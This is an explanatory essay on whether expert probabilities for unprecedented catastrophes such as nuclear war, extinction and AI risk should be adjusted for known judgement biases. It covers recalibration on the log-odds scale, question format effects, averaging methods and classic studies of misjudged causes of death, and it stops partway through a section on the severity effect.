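# Should expert estimates of unprecedented catastrophes be corrected for known biases?

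## What it means to correct an expert's probability

Experts in several fields publish probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes, which are disasters of a kind or size that has never occurred, such as human extinction or a nuclear war that kills tens of millions of people. Nobody can count how often such disasters happen, and many of the published probabilities rest on judgement. Psychologists have found that people misjudge risk in fairly regular ways, so some analysts propose adjusting the probabilities before anyone acts on them.

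Open Nuclear Network (2024), for example, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the survey and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The experts' median answer was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent, according to the study's press release, PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*.

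Suppose an analyst proposes to halve the 5 per cent estimate, reasoning that people exaggerate dangers. Halving it assumes that the estimate is twice what it should be, and the analyst needs evidence for both the direction and the size of that error.

### Calibration and the record it needs

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) surveys how researchers estimate the probability of human extinction and similar disasters. It distinguishes two notions of probability. A frequentist probability reflects how often something happens over many trials. For example, a fair die shows a six in about one throw in six. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief, which its holder should be able to justify and revise as evidence comes in. The 5 per cent can only be a degree of belief. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base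 in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) makes the same point about extinction, which has no relative frequency because it has never happened to humans.

Degrees of belief can still be measurably wrong, but measuring the error requires many stated probabilities. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events given a 10 per cent probability, one in ten should occur. Weather forecasters are the usual example because they issue probabilities every day and soon learn what happened. As early as 1977, Murphy and Winkler reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could reliably give well-calibrated probabilities.

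Events do not always happen as often as forecasters' probabilities imply. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 rain forecasts from the American broadcaster against records from nearby weather stations. On 4,930 occasions the channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day. If those forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have rained on about 986 of those occasions, but it rained on about 270, or 5.5 per cent. The gap is too large to be luck, because with that many forecasts a calibrated forecaster would see rain between 18.5 and 21.5 per cent of the time in 99 cases out of 100. The channel's forecasts from 40 to 90 per cent needed no adjustment.

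Anyone who saw "20 per cent" on the channel's website in those years therefore had good reason to read it as 5 or 6 per cent. Correcting a stated probability in this way, with a rule fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, is called recalibration.

Bias is error that leans one way on average. In the same data, same-day forecasts averaged 23.2 per cent and rain fell 18.0 per cent of the time, so the channel overstated the chance of rain by about five percentage points on average. Noise is scatter that does not lean either way, as when one person gives different answers on different days. Subtracting a constant from an estimate does not reduce noise. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a failure to align AI with human intentions puts roughly 10 per cent of the future's expected value at stake, then said, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers" (quoted in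 the database of risk estimates compiled by Aird, 2020).

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. In Bickel and Kim's sample, it rained in about 21 per cent of the forecast periods. A forecaster who said "21 per cent" every day would be well calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) calls such forecasts calibrated but not sharp.

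### The recalibration rule

Statisticians usually make corrections on a scale of log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), so 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that: −2.944 for 5 per cent, 0 for 50 per cent, +2.944 for 95 per cent. The scale has no ends, which means that no correction can push a probability below 0 or above 100 per cent. The general rule is a straight line:

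corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The number a shifts every estimate by the same amount. The number b pushes estimates away from 50 per cent if it is above 1, which forecasters call extremizing, and pulls them towards 50 per cent if it is below 1. With a = 0 and b = 1, the estimates stay the same. The rule needs only a list of stated probabilities and their outcomes, and *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) stresses that it works for any forecaster, however the predictions were made.

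Halving the odds corresponds to a = −0.693 with b = 1. For the nuclear panel, that gives −2.944 − 0.693 = −3.637, or odds of 1 to 38, which is 2.6 per cent. Leaving a at 0 and setting b = 1.2 gives −3.533, or 2.8 per cent. The two corrections give similar results here but diverge at higher probabilities. A stated 60 per cent falls to 43 per cent under the first correction and rises to 62 per cent under the second. The claim that people exaggerate dangers is therefore different from the claim that they exaggerate rare events. Correcting for exaggerated dangers changes a, which lowers every estimate of a disaster. Correcting for exaggerated rare events changes b, which lowers estimates below 50 per cent but raises those above it.

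A straight line is also a simplification. The shift that corrects The Weather Channel's 20 per cent forecasts (a of about −1.46) would turn its 40 per cent forecasts, which were already well calibrated, into 13 per cent.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) shows how much b can vary. It fitted the rule to data from 353 million trades on prediction markets, where a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so traders can read its price as a probability. In political markets a week before the outcome, b was about 1.83, so a price of 70 cents meant a probability of about 83 per cent. Weather contracts in their last hour had a b of 0.69, which means their prices were too extreme. Applying some of Le's slopes to the nuclear panel's 5 per cent, with a equal to 0, gives the following results.

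| Market and time before the outcome | b | 5 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, under an hour | 0.69 | 11.6 per cent |
| Entertainment, over a month | 0.96 | 5.6 per cent |
| Finance, over a month | 1.20 | 2.8 per cent |
| Politics, two days to a month | 1.83 | 0.5 per cent |

The highest result is about 25 times the lowest. Some of that spread isn't real, since Le attributes roughly half of the raw variation in slopes to estimation noise. An analyst who wants to cut the 5 per cent can also point out that five of the six fields had slopes above 1 for forecasts more than a month ahead. But two decades is much longer than a month, and people who use the rule professionally are wary of applying it even to similar cases. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025), for example, fits new values of a and b for each diagnosis.

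### Correcting without a record

The panel has no scored forecasts of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, so there is no data for estimating a and b. By the formula that Bickel and Kim used for rain, it would take about 350 scored forecasts of 5 per cent to bring the margin of error down to three percentage points either way. Anyone correcting the panel's estimate therefore has to take a and b from elsewhere, and there are three possible sources.

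The obvious place to look for evidence of bias is in other tasks. Laboratory experiments, markets and forecasting tournaments all include questions that get answers. One such tournament is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. If people overstate small probabilities on these questions, they may also overstate the probability of unprecedented catastrophes. Beard and colleagues consider testing experts this way, for instance by scoring AI specialists on near-term milestones in their field, but they see no obvious way to tell how success at short-term predictions relates to success at long-term ones.

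A base rate can also justify a correction. The analyst works out how often events like the feared one have occurred and moves the expert's number towards that frequency. This is called shrinkage, and it should be stronger the noisier the estimate is. Suppose that the comparable cases suggest 1 per cent (log-odds −4.595) and that the analyst trusts them exactly as much as the panel's 5 per cent. The corrected estimate is the midpoint on the log-odds scale, −3.77, or 2.3 per cent. This is the recalibration rule again, with b = 0.5 and a equal to half of −4.595. The slopes from political markets put b well above 1, yet both corrections lower the 5 per cent. With a base rate of 10 per cent, shrinkage would have raised it. The choice of comparable cases therefore matters a great deal, and it matters more than usual for these events because, as Beard and colleagues observe, evidence about existential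 risk is too sparse to outweigh the starting value, as later evidence does in most sciences.

The remaining ground for correcting an estimate is a model of how it arose. Such a model probably explains the Weather Channel's error. Its forecasters changed a verbal forecast, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then altered the underlying probabilities as little as it could. Everything up to 29 per cent counted as dry, so Bickel and Kim suspect that the software treated all the low probabilities as nearly the same. Someone who knew this would have distrusted the low forecasts and left those in the 40s uncorrected, even without checking how often it rained. For catastrophe estimates, similar possible sources of error include the format of the question and the way people become experts on disaster.

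Knowing how an estimate was made can also be a reason not to lower it. Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war from the frequency of crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Beard and colleagues, he openly chose his evidence so as not to seem alarmist. An analyst who halved Hellman's figure to correct for exaggeration would be lowering an estimate that Hellman had already lowered.

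### How far apart the published estimates are

The best-known estimate in the field comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recalled his estimates for the four risks under discussion: 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He thought the climate risk had since fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, but he gave no new numbers because the old ones were heavily rounded and no risk had changed enough to alter them.

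Other estimates vary widely. Aird lists a median of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, and 1 per cent for existential catastrophe this century from the philosopher William MacAskill. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. On AI alone, James Fodor answered Ord's 10 per cent with 0.05 per cent. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, while the proposed correction would change Ord's by a factor of two. Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence, since Aird warns that many of these people had probably seen each other's figures.

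In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support such figures, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, compared the practice to making up a number. Their objection differs from the analyst's. If they are right, nobody can say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the sensible response is to give it less weight.

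Part of the disagreement comes from method. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and grouped their methods into a few families. Some researchers argue from general principles, as in the "doomsday argument", which infers humanity's likely lifespan from the position of people alive now in the whole of human history. Others build models that extrapolate from smaller disasters to larger ones or multiply the conditional probabilities of events in a chain. Many ask people for their judgement, and 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Structured procedures refine how opinions are gathered. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts revise their answers over several rounds after reading one another's anonymous reasons.

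Beard and colleagues found that no method was best overall, and using a model does not guarantee that experts will agree. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same model, and his result differed from theirs by more than seven orders of magnitude.

The experts were also estimating different things. Rees was asking whether present civilisation would survive the century, and the conference participants whether the species would. Ord's 1 in 1,000 is the chance, over a hundred years, of a nuclear war from which humanity's prospects never recover, while the nuclear panel's 5 per cent is the chance, over about twenty years, of one that kills 10 million people. Ord and the panel could therefore both be right.

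## Checking the question before correcting the answer

Before choosing values of a and b, an analyst needs to know exactly which event the estimate refers to, what period it covers and what conditions it depends on.

### Event, period and condition

XPT participants estimated the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and the chance that at least 10 per cent of the world's population would die within a five-year period before then. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gave the participants' median answers in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The last row of the table adds the nuclear panel, which was made up of different people.

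| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 6 per cent | 1 per cent |
| At least 10 per cent of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people before 2045 | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |

The XPT's experts put the chance of extinction at 6 per cent, six times the superforecasters' estimate, and the chance of the smaller disaster at 20 per cent, about twice the superforecasters' 9. Halving the experts' odds would lower their estimate for the smaller disaster to 11 per cent, close to the superforecasters' figure. Their estimate for extinction would fall to 3.1 per cent, still about three times the superforecasters'.

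Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough probability that a disaster of the smaller kind goes on to kill everyone. It is about 30 per cent using the experts' medians and about 11 per cent using the superforecasters'. So a good part of the disagreement is about whether humanity would survive the loss of 800 million people or more. Evidence that people exaggerate how often disasters start would not settle that question.

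The period matters because a longer one leaves more time for something to go wrong. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over n years corresponds to a yearly probability of

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Ord's 1 in 6 over a century is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), which is 0.18 per cent, or about 1 in 550. The nuclear panel's 5 per cent over roughly twenty years is equivalent to 0.26 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance over a century would be 23 per cent, which is the figure to compare with Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The remaining gap must come from the difference between the two events or from real disagreement.

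The effect of a correction also depends on the period the estimate covers. Setting b = 1.2 reduced the panel's twenty-year estimate from 5 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Applying the same rule to the yearly figure of 0.26 per cent, then converting back to twenty years, gives 1.5 per cent. The yearly figure is further from 50 per cent, so extremizing reduces it by a larger proportion. Halving the odds gives nearly the same result either way, 2.6 per cent from the twenty-year figure and 2.5 per cent from the yearly one. Anyone who takes a value of b from earlier work should therefore check what period the original forecasts covered.

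The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, and many forecasters think it won't. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The sceptics put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, and the worried group put it at 25 per cent. Both groups also considered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, including the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance of these outcomes at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. A constant risk that adds up to 30 per cent over 1,000 years would give about 2.7 per cent by 2100, which is 27 times the sceptics' figure for extinction. The sceptics may expect the danger to come later, or they may think the lesser catastrophes are much more likely. We can't tell which from these answers, because the period and the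 outcome changed together.

Some published probabilities apply only if another event happens first. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022. The assessment put the chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. If encirclement had a 1 in 10 chance, that route would add 5 percentage points to the overall risk.

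In 2024 Kwong and colleagues held three workshops at which experts estimated how far a crisis that had already killed 25 people would escalate. The estimates covered the whole crisis, however long it lasted, although the forecasters present had expected a fixed time limit. Turning the answers into a yearly risk would also require an estimate of how often such crises begin.

A much-quoted 2023 survey of AI researchers has a similar gap. Its question was about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question combines two outcomes, and because it gives no date, the 5 per cent can't be converted to a yearly probability.

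### The public survey

Even when the event and the date are fixed, the form of the question can change the answer enormously. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates online through Prolific. Most were from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who co-wrote an account of the tournament with the institute. Their median estimates were 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

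The researchers then surveyed the same group again, but first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), being killed by lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million. These were lower than the group's earlier estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

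The survey can't show what caused the fall. The format changed from percentages to "1 in X" at the same time as the examples appeared, and the respondents had already answered the question once. Separating these influences would take one group that saw the examples and answered in percentages, and another that wrote "1 in X" without seeing them.

The response format probably accounts for some of it. People generally perceive "5 per cent" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). A respondent who vaguely feels that extinction is a small risk would therefore give a lower probability when answering as 1 in X than when answering as a percentage. The only direct comparison of response formats here comes from avalanche forecasts in Scotland. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found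 that people who judged how many slopes or days in 100 would have an avalanche sometimes gave lower averages than people who answered in percentages. But they answered in whole numbers, and the median answers for the five danger levels ran from 5 to 90, so the study provides little evidence about risks of one in a million.

The examples influenced some respondents. When the institute repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. Karger thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they were just trying to say that, 1 in 15 million may mean little more than "hardly any chance".

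Percentages can mislead in the same way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was optimistic that AI would not cause human extinction. When asked whether that meant there was no chance, Khan said the chance was not zero, maybe 15 per cent.

Examples can also push estimates up. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

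Suppose an analyst still wanted to turn the survey into a correction. The fall from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million takes the log-odds from −2.94 to −16.52. Either a constant shift (a = −13.58, b = 1) or a multiplier (a = 0, b = 5.61) would produce that change. The shift would turn the superforecasters' 1 per cent into 1 in 78 million, and the multiplier would turn it into 1 in 160 billion.

The shift predicts a public estimate of 1 in 39 million for AI, close to the actual median of 1 in 30 million. But the same people answered both questions after seeing the same examples. If those examples had stopped at 1 in 1,000, the shift would probably have been much smaller.

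### Whether experts would change their answers as much

The estimates of the tournament's main participants would probably move less. Most of the experts already had considered views on their subject, so a list of examples would influence them less. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and should notice that 0.001 per cent and 1 in 100,000 are the same number. The nuclear panel's participants also had hours to check what a percentage implied.

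The effect on superforecasters could be smaller than on the public and still be large. If changing the format lowered their estimate by a factor of 750, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 1 per cent would become 1 in 75,000.

Milder changes of format have affected even experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked AI researchers for forecasts in two ways. One version asked for the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. The other asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent person's answers to both would lie on a single curve, but the framing affected the answers to every prediction question. The survey's organisers averaged the two versions, which gives a usable number but does not show which version was closer to the truth.

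In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the low-probability examples on experts or superforecasters. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how to ask about small probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produced more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether the finding would hold up. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the institute's research page included a monthly expert panel on AI, a benchmark for forecasts by language models and a report on the XPT's short-term accuracy, none of which tests question formats.

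Researchers can run such tests on risks with known frequencies, such as death by lightning. Extinction has no known frequency, and Karger suggested working towards it in stages, for example by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning fifty years from now. The Forecasting Research Institute has also planned tests in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probability. Good answers there would be some reason to trust a format on extinction, though not proof.

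### Which average to use

A panel's overall estimate also depends on the method used to combine its members' answers. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear detonation over London in the following month. Kwong and colleagues report that the answers ranged from 0.000000005 per cent (1 in 20 billion) to 0.02 per cent (1 in 5,000). The highest was four million times the lowest, which they round up to seven orders of magnitude.

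The ordinary mean of those two extremes is about 1 in 10,000. Their geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms and converting back, is 1 in 10 million. The median of the whole group would depend on the estimates in between.

Real panels show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The AI researchers whose median was 5 per cent had a mean of 16.2 per cent. In the XPT's data, excluding forecasts of exactly zero, the mean yearly risk of extinction up to 2100 is 0.165 per cent, the median is 0.029 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.014 per cent. Using the mean instead of the geometric mean raises the estimate by a factor of about twelve, a far larger change than the proposed halving.

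The ordinary mean makes sense for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right and wants to know the expected harm. But high answers dominate it. If 99 people say one in a million and one says 10 per cent, the mean is 0.1 per cent. The geometric mean is sensitive to low answers instead. A careless "one in a trillion" lowers it a lot, and a single zero makes it zero. Five superforecasters in the XPT gave zero for extinction. The median is a sensible headline figure because neither kind of outlier affects it much, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried people are.

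Expert estimates can vary widely for reasons other than noise. Kwong and colleagues attribute the spread in their workshops mainly to profound disagreements about how nuclear crises escalate. Participants disagreed, for instance, about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after a further 100 deaths. Averaging their numbers would produce a single estimate without resolving these disagreements.

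### Better ways to ask

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes three remedies for unstable answers about small probabilities. One reverses the usual question. The researcher names a probability, such as 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the forecaster chooses the number of deaths that matches it. The forecaster doesn't have to pick from a ready-made set of answers or invent a tiny probability. But when the 2017 survey of AI researchers used a similar reversal, asking for years instead of probabilities, the answers changed. The method therefore needs testing on questions with known outcomes before anyone treats its results as the correct ones.

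The second remedy is a conditional tree, which replaces one remote event with a series of nearer ones. In an illustration by Karger and colleagues, forecasters first judge whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030 (50 per cent). They then judge whether world economic growth will pass 15 per cent a year by 2045 (45 per cent if AI is strong, 10 per cent if it isn't). Finally, they estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. This is 20 per cent with strong AI and fast growth, 8 per cent with strong AI and slower growth, 5 per cent with weak AI and fast growth, and 1 per cent with weak AI and slower growth. Weighting each outcome by the chance of reaching it gives 4.5 + 2.2 + 0.25 + 0.45, or 7.4 per cent overall. Few of the probabilities forecasters must judge are very small, and the tree shows that the 20 per cent applies only if AI is strong and growth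 is fast.

The remaining proposal concerns how to reward accuracy. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which Karger and colleagues write as 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. If a rare disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1 per cent scores 1.96 and one who gave it one in a million scores 2.00, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about the difference. Under the logarithmic score, ln(f), they get −4.6 and −13.8, and anyone who said zero gets minus infinity. Both rules reward honest answers, but differences between small probabilities affect the logarithmic score much more. It can still only be applied once the outcome is known, so it is most useful for training people on questions that resolve soon.

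Karger and colleagues also recommend practice with probabilities below 1 per cent and checks for contradictions. For example, if a forecaster gives war a lower chance over three years than in one of those years, anyone can spot the mistake before the outcome is known.

For the nuclear panel, the analyst could ask the same experts again about the same event and date. Half would answer in percentages and half as 1 in X, and some in each half would see both common and rare events for comparison. Everyone would give a yearly figure and a figure for the whole period. If the answers ranged from 5 per cent to 1 in 10,000 depending on the format, the panel would have no stable estimate to correct, and no choice of a or b would produce one. If the answers all stayed near 5 per cent, the format would not be the problem, and the analyst would need evidence that the experts themselves exaggerate before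 halving the number.

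## What experiments show about overestimating bad events

Much of the case for lowering estimates of disaster goes back to experiments in the 1970s. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often Americans died of 41 causes, such as botulism and heart disease, and compared the answers with official statistics.

### The 41 causes of death

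In the simplest experiment, 74 people recruited through a campus newspaper advertisement estimated how many people each cause killed per year. As a starting point, the researchers told 40 of them that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. After dropping four people with extreme answers, the researchers took the geometric mean of the remaining estimates. The table shows some of the results.

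| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, road accident group | Estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups tended to overestimate deaths from the rarest causes and underestimate deaths from the common ones, a pattern that Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias. The road accident group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year, and the electrocution group at about 250. In a country of 205 million people, those are yearly risks of about 1 in 256,000 and 1 in 820,000. The nuclear panel's estimate of about 1 in 390 a year would not have counted as rare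 on this list. The starting figure also affected the estimates, with the group that had heard the larger number giving higher ones for 34 of the 41 causes.

When the researchers fitted a curve to the estimates, they found a second pattern: particular causes lay above or below it. The road accident group's estimates were 2.1 times the curve's value for homicide, 1.8 times for tornadoes and a third for diabetes. This secondary bias is the source of the common claim that people overestimate dramatic deaths. "Overestimate" here means relative to the curve, as both groups thought that homicide killed fewer than half as many people as it did.

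Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If so, news coverage could distort people's estimates. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more people.

Another experiment asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which of two causes of death was more common, and by what factor. The researchers regarded the League members as among the best-informed citizens in town. The students picked the right cause 71 per cent of the time and the League members 77 per cent. The typical student's ratio was wrong by a factor of 22.5, and the typical League member's by a factor of 17.6. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but the students on average thought accidents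 killed 25 times as many as strokes.

Warning people about bias did not help. The researchers told 30 students that vivid and well-publicised deaths seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this influence their answers. These students did no better than 22 who got no warning. In a follow-up, students tried to improve earlier wrong answers. Those who had read about the likely causes of error improved 53.8 per cent of the answers, compared with 52.4 per cent for those who had not. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that the best remedy for the primary bias might be a statistical correction, such as the rule with a and b.

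### How noise can produce the same pattern

Random error could produce the primary bias even if nobody were afraid. Suppose three risks kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people a year, and forty people judge each one, choosing only from those three numbers. Most are right, and the rest choose a neighbouring number at random. The average estimate is then too high for the smallest risk and too low for the largest.

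| Actual deaths | Answered 10 | Answered 100 | Answered 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Wrong answers about the rarest risk can only be too high, because no lower answer is possible. The geometric mean of the answers is 18 in the first row, so people seem to overestimate the rare risk, and 560 in the last row, so they seem to underestimate the common one. Statisticians call this pattern regression towards the mean.

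Grouping people by their answer, down the columns, reverses the result. Of the 40 people who answered "10", ten were judging a risk that kills 100, so the geometric mean of actual deaths for that answer is 18. For the answer "1,000", it is 560. On average, the low answers are now too low and the high answers too high.

An analyst who wants to correct a published estimate knows the estimate but not the true value, so the relevant evidence is data grouped by estimate. The Weather Channel study grouped its forecasts by the probability stated, but the lethal-events study grouped estimates by the true number of deaths. Even if the lethal-events result is sound, it doesn't follow that a low estimate should be lowered.

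The reversal also occurs in real data. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) reports estimates from 45 students in Berlin, who judged how many people died each year in Germany from the same 41 causes. The students knew that about 850,000 people died there in a typical year. According to the curves fitted to their answers, they typically estimated about 45 deaths for a cause that killed 10 people, but when they estimated 10, the cause typically killed about 61. For a cause that killed 100,000 people, they typically estimated about 18,000 deaths, but when they estimated 100,000, the cause typically killed about 56,000.

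Hertwig and colleagues also calculated how often the scatter in these estimates would lead people to choose wrongly when asked which of two causes killed more. For 106 pairs of causes, they compared the expected share of wrong choices with the choices 45 students had made. The correlation was 0.84, and for 82 pairs the students made fewer mistakes than scatter alone would produce.

Noise alone should have made the two curves for the German estimates mirror images, but they weren't quite, so it may not explain everything. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may avoid very large numbers, or may sensibly pull uncertain estimates towards a typical value, neither of which involves fear. The students' estimates for the 41 causes, and other groups' estimates for cancers and infections, were off by a factor of about three on average, the same average error an earlier study had found in estimates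 of countries' populations.

The original experiments contain another sign that noise matters. Lichtenstein and colleagues also asked students to compare English words by how often they appear in print, and occupations by how many Americans work in them. If people judged ratios without flattening them, a line fitted to their answers on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1.

| What students compared | Correlation with the true ratios | Slope |
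|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Occupations | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Causes of death | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The flattening was greater where answers tracked the truth less closely, as the regression account predicts. It also appeared for occupations, such as baker and upholsterer, which people have little reason to fear. The comparison isn't perfect, because the three lists covered different ranges. Lichtenstein and colleagues also offered other explanations, including anchoring, in which people start from some number and adjust it too little.

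The same thing can happen to probabilities. Suppose that an event has a 2 per cent chance and nine people in ten say so, while the tenth picks a number at random between 0 and 100. The average answer is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50, or 6.8 per cent. For an event with a 98 per cent chance, the average is 93.2 per cent. These averages are the same whether the event is good or bad. Setting a to 0 and b to about 1.49 would correct both of them. But the median answers are already correct, at 2 and 98 per cent, so the same adjustment would make them wrong. The nuclear panel's 5 per cent is a median, so careless answers of this kind would hardly have raised it.

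### Are dramatic deaths a special case?

Regression towards the mean explains why people might overestimate rare causes of death in general, but not why they would overestimate tornadoes more than other causes that are just as rare. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) tested whether people do overestimate dramatic causes more than equally rare ones. The 1978 researchers had picked out the dramatic causes by looking at which ones lay above the curve and had not tested the difference statistically.

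Pachur reanalysed their data along with two later sets that used the same causes of death, one from 45 people in Germany and one from 85 in Switzerland. All three included some measure of media coverage. He used the original researchers' descriptions to class 22 causes as dramatic, such as floods and homicide, and 17 as undramatic, such as asthma and stroke. He then checked whether the dramatic causes ranked higher by media coverage and by people's estimates than by actual deaths.

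The media favoured dramatic deaths. Across the three data sets, dramatic causes ranked about 10 places higher in media coverage than their death counts warranted, relative to undramatic causes. In people's estimates, the difference was about 1 place out of 41, with a plausible range from 1 place lower to 4 places higher. The data were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to the estimates as if it did.

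Only the American data from the 1970s showed the effect, and that evidence was moderate. The German and Swiss data favoured no effect. Pachur found eight more data sets that recorded estimates but not media coverage, and most of them showed no sign of it either.

People may have relied on deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances. These deaths predicted the estimates in all three countries, while media coverage did so only in the American data. Relying on them would also explain why the estimates weren't worse. When Hertwig and colleagues asked 40 people to list such deaths, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the national one. This source of information isn't available for unprecedented catastrophes, because nobody knows anyone who has died in one.

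If people doubled every estimate, the ranking would stay the same, so an analysis of rankings would miss the overestimation. Every item on the list is also a way of dying, so these studies can't show whether people judge bad events to be more likely than equally frequent harmless ones.

### The severity effect

It is difficult to test directly whether an event's severity makes people overestimate its probability, because very bad events are usually rarer than mildly bad ones. If people overestimate the probability of rare events for any reason, severity will seem to be the cause. Earlier experiments often asked people what probability a doctor means by calling an illness "possible". Some found that people gave higher numbers when the illness was worse, and others found that they gave lower ones. Either result could reflect how people use words, without showing how likely they think the illness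 is.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided the problem by showing everyone the same objective probability. Participants saw a grid of 2,236 cells, each representing an apple tree. Grey trees had good apples and yellow trees had bad ones. The yellow cells made up less than 5 per cent of one grid, half of another and more than 90 per cent of the third. Participants estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter picking an apple at random would pick from a yellow tree. Half read that the bad apples were sour, and half that they were deadly.

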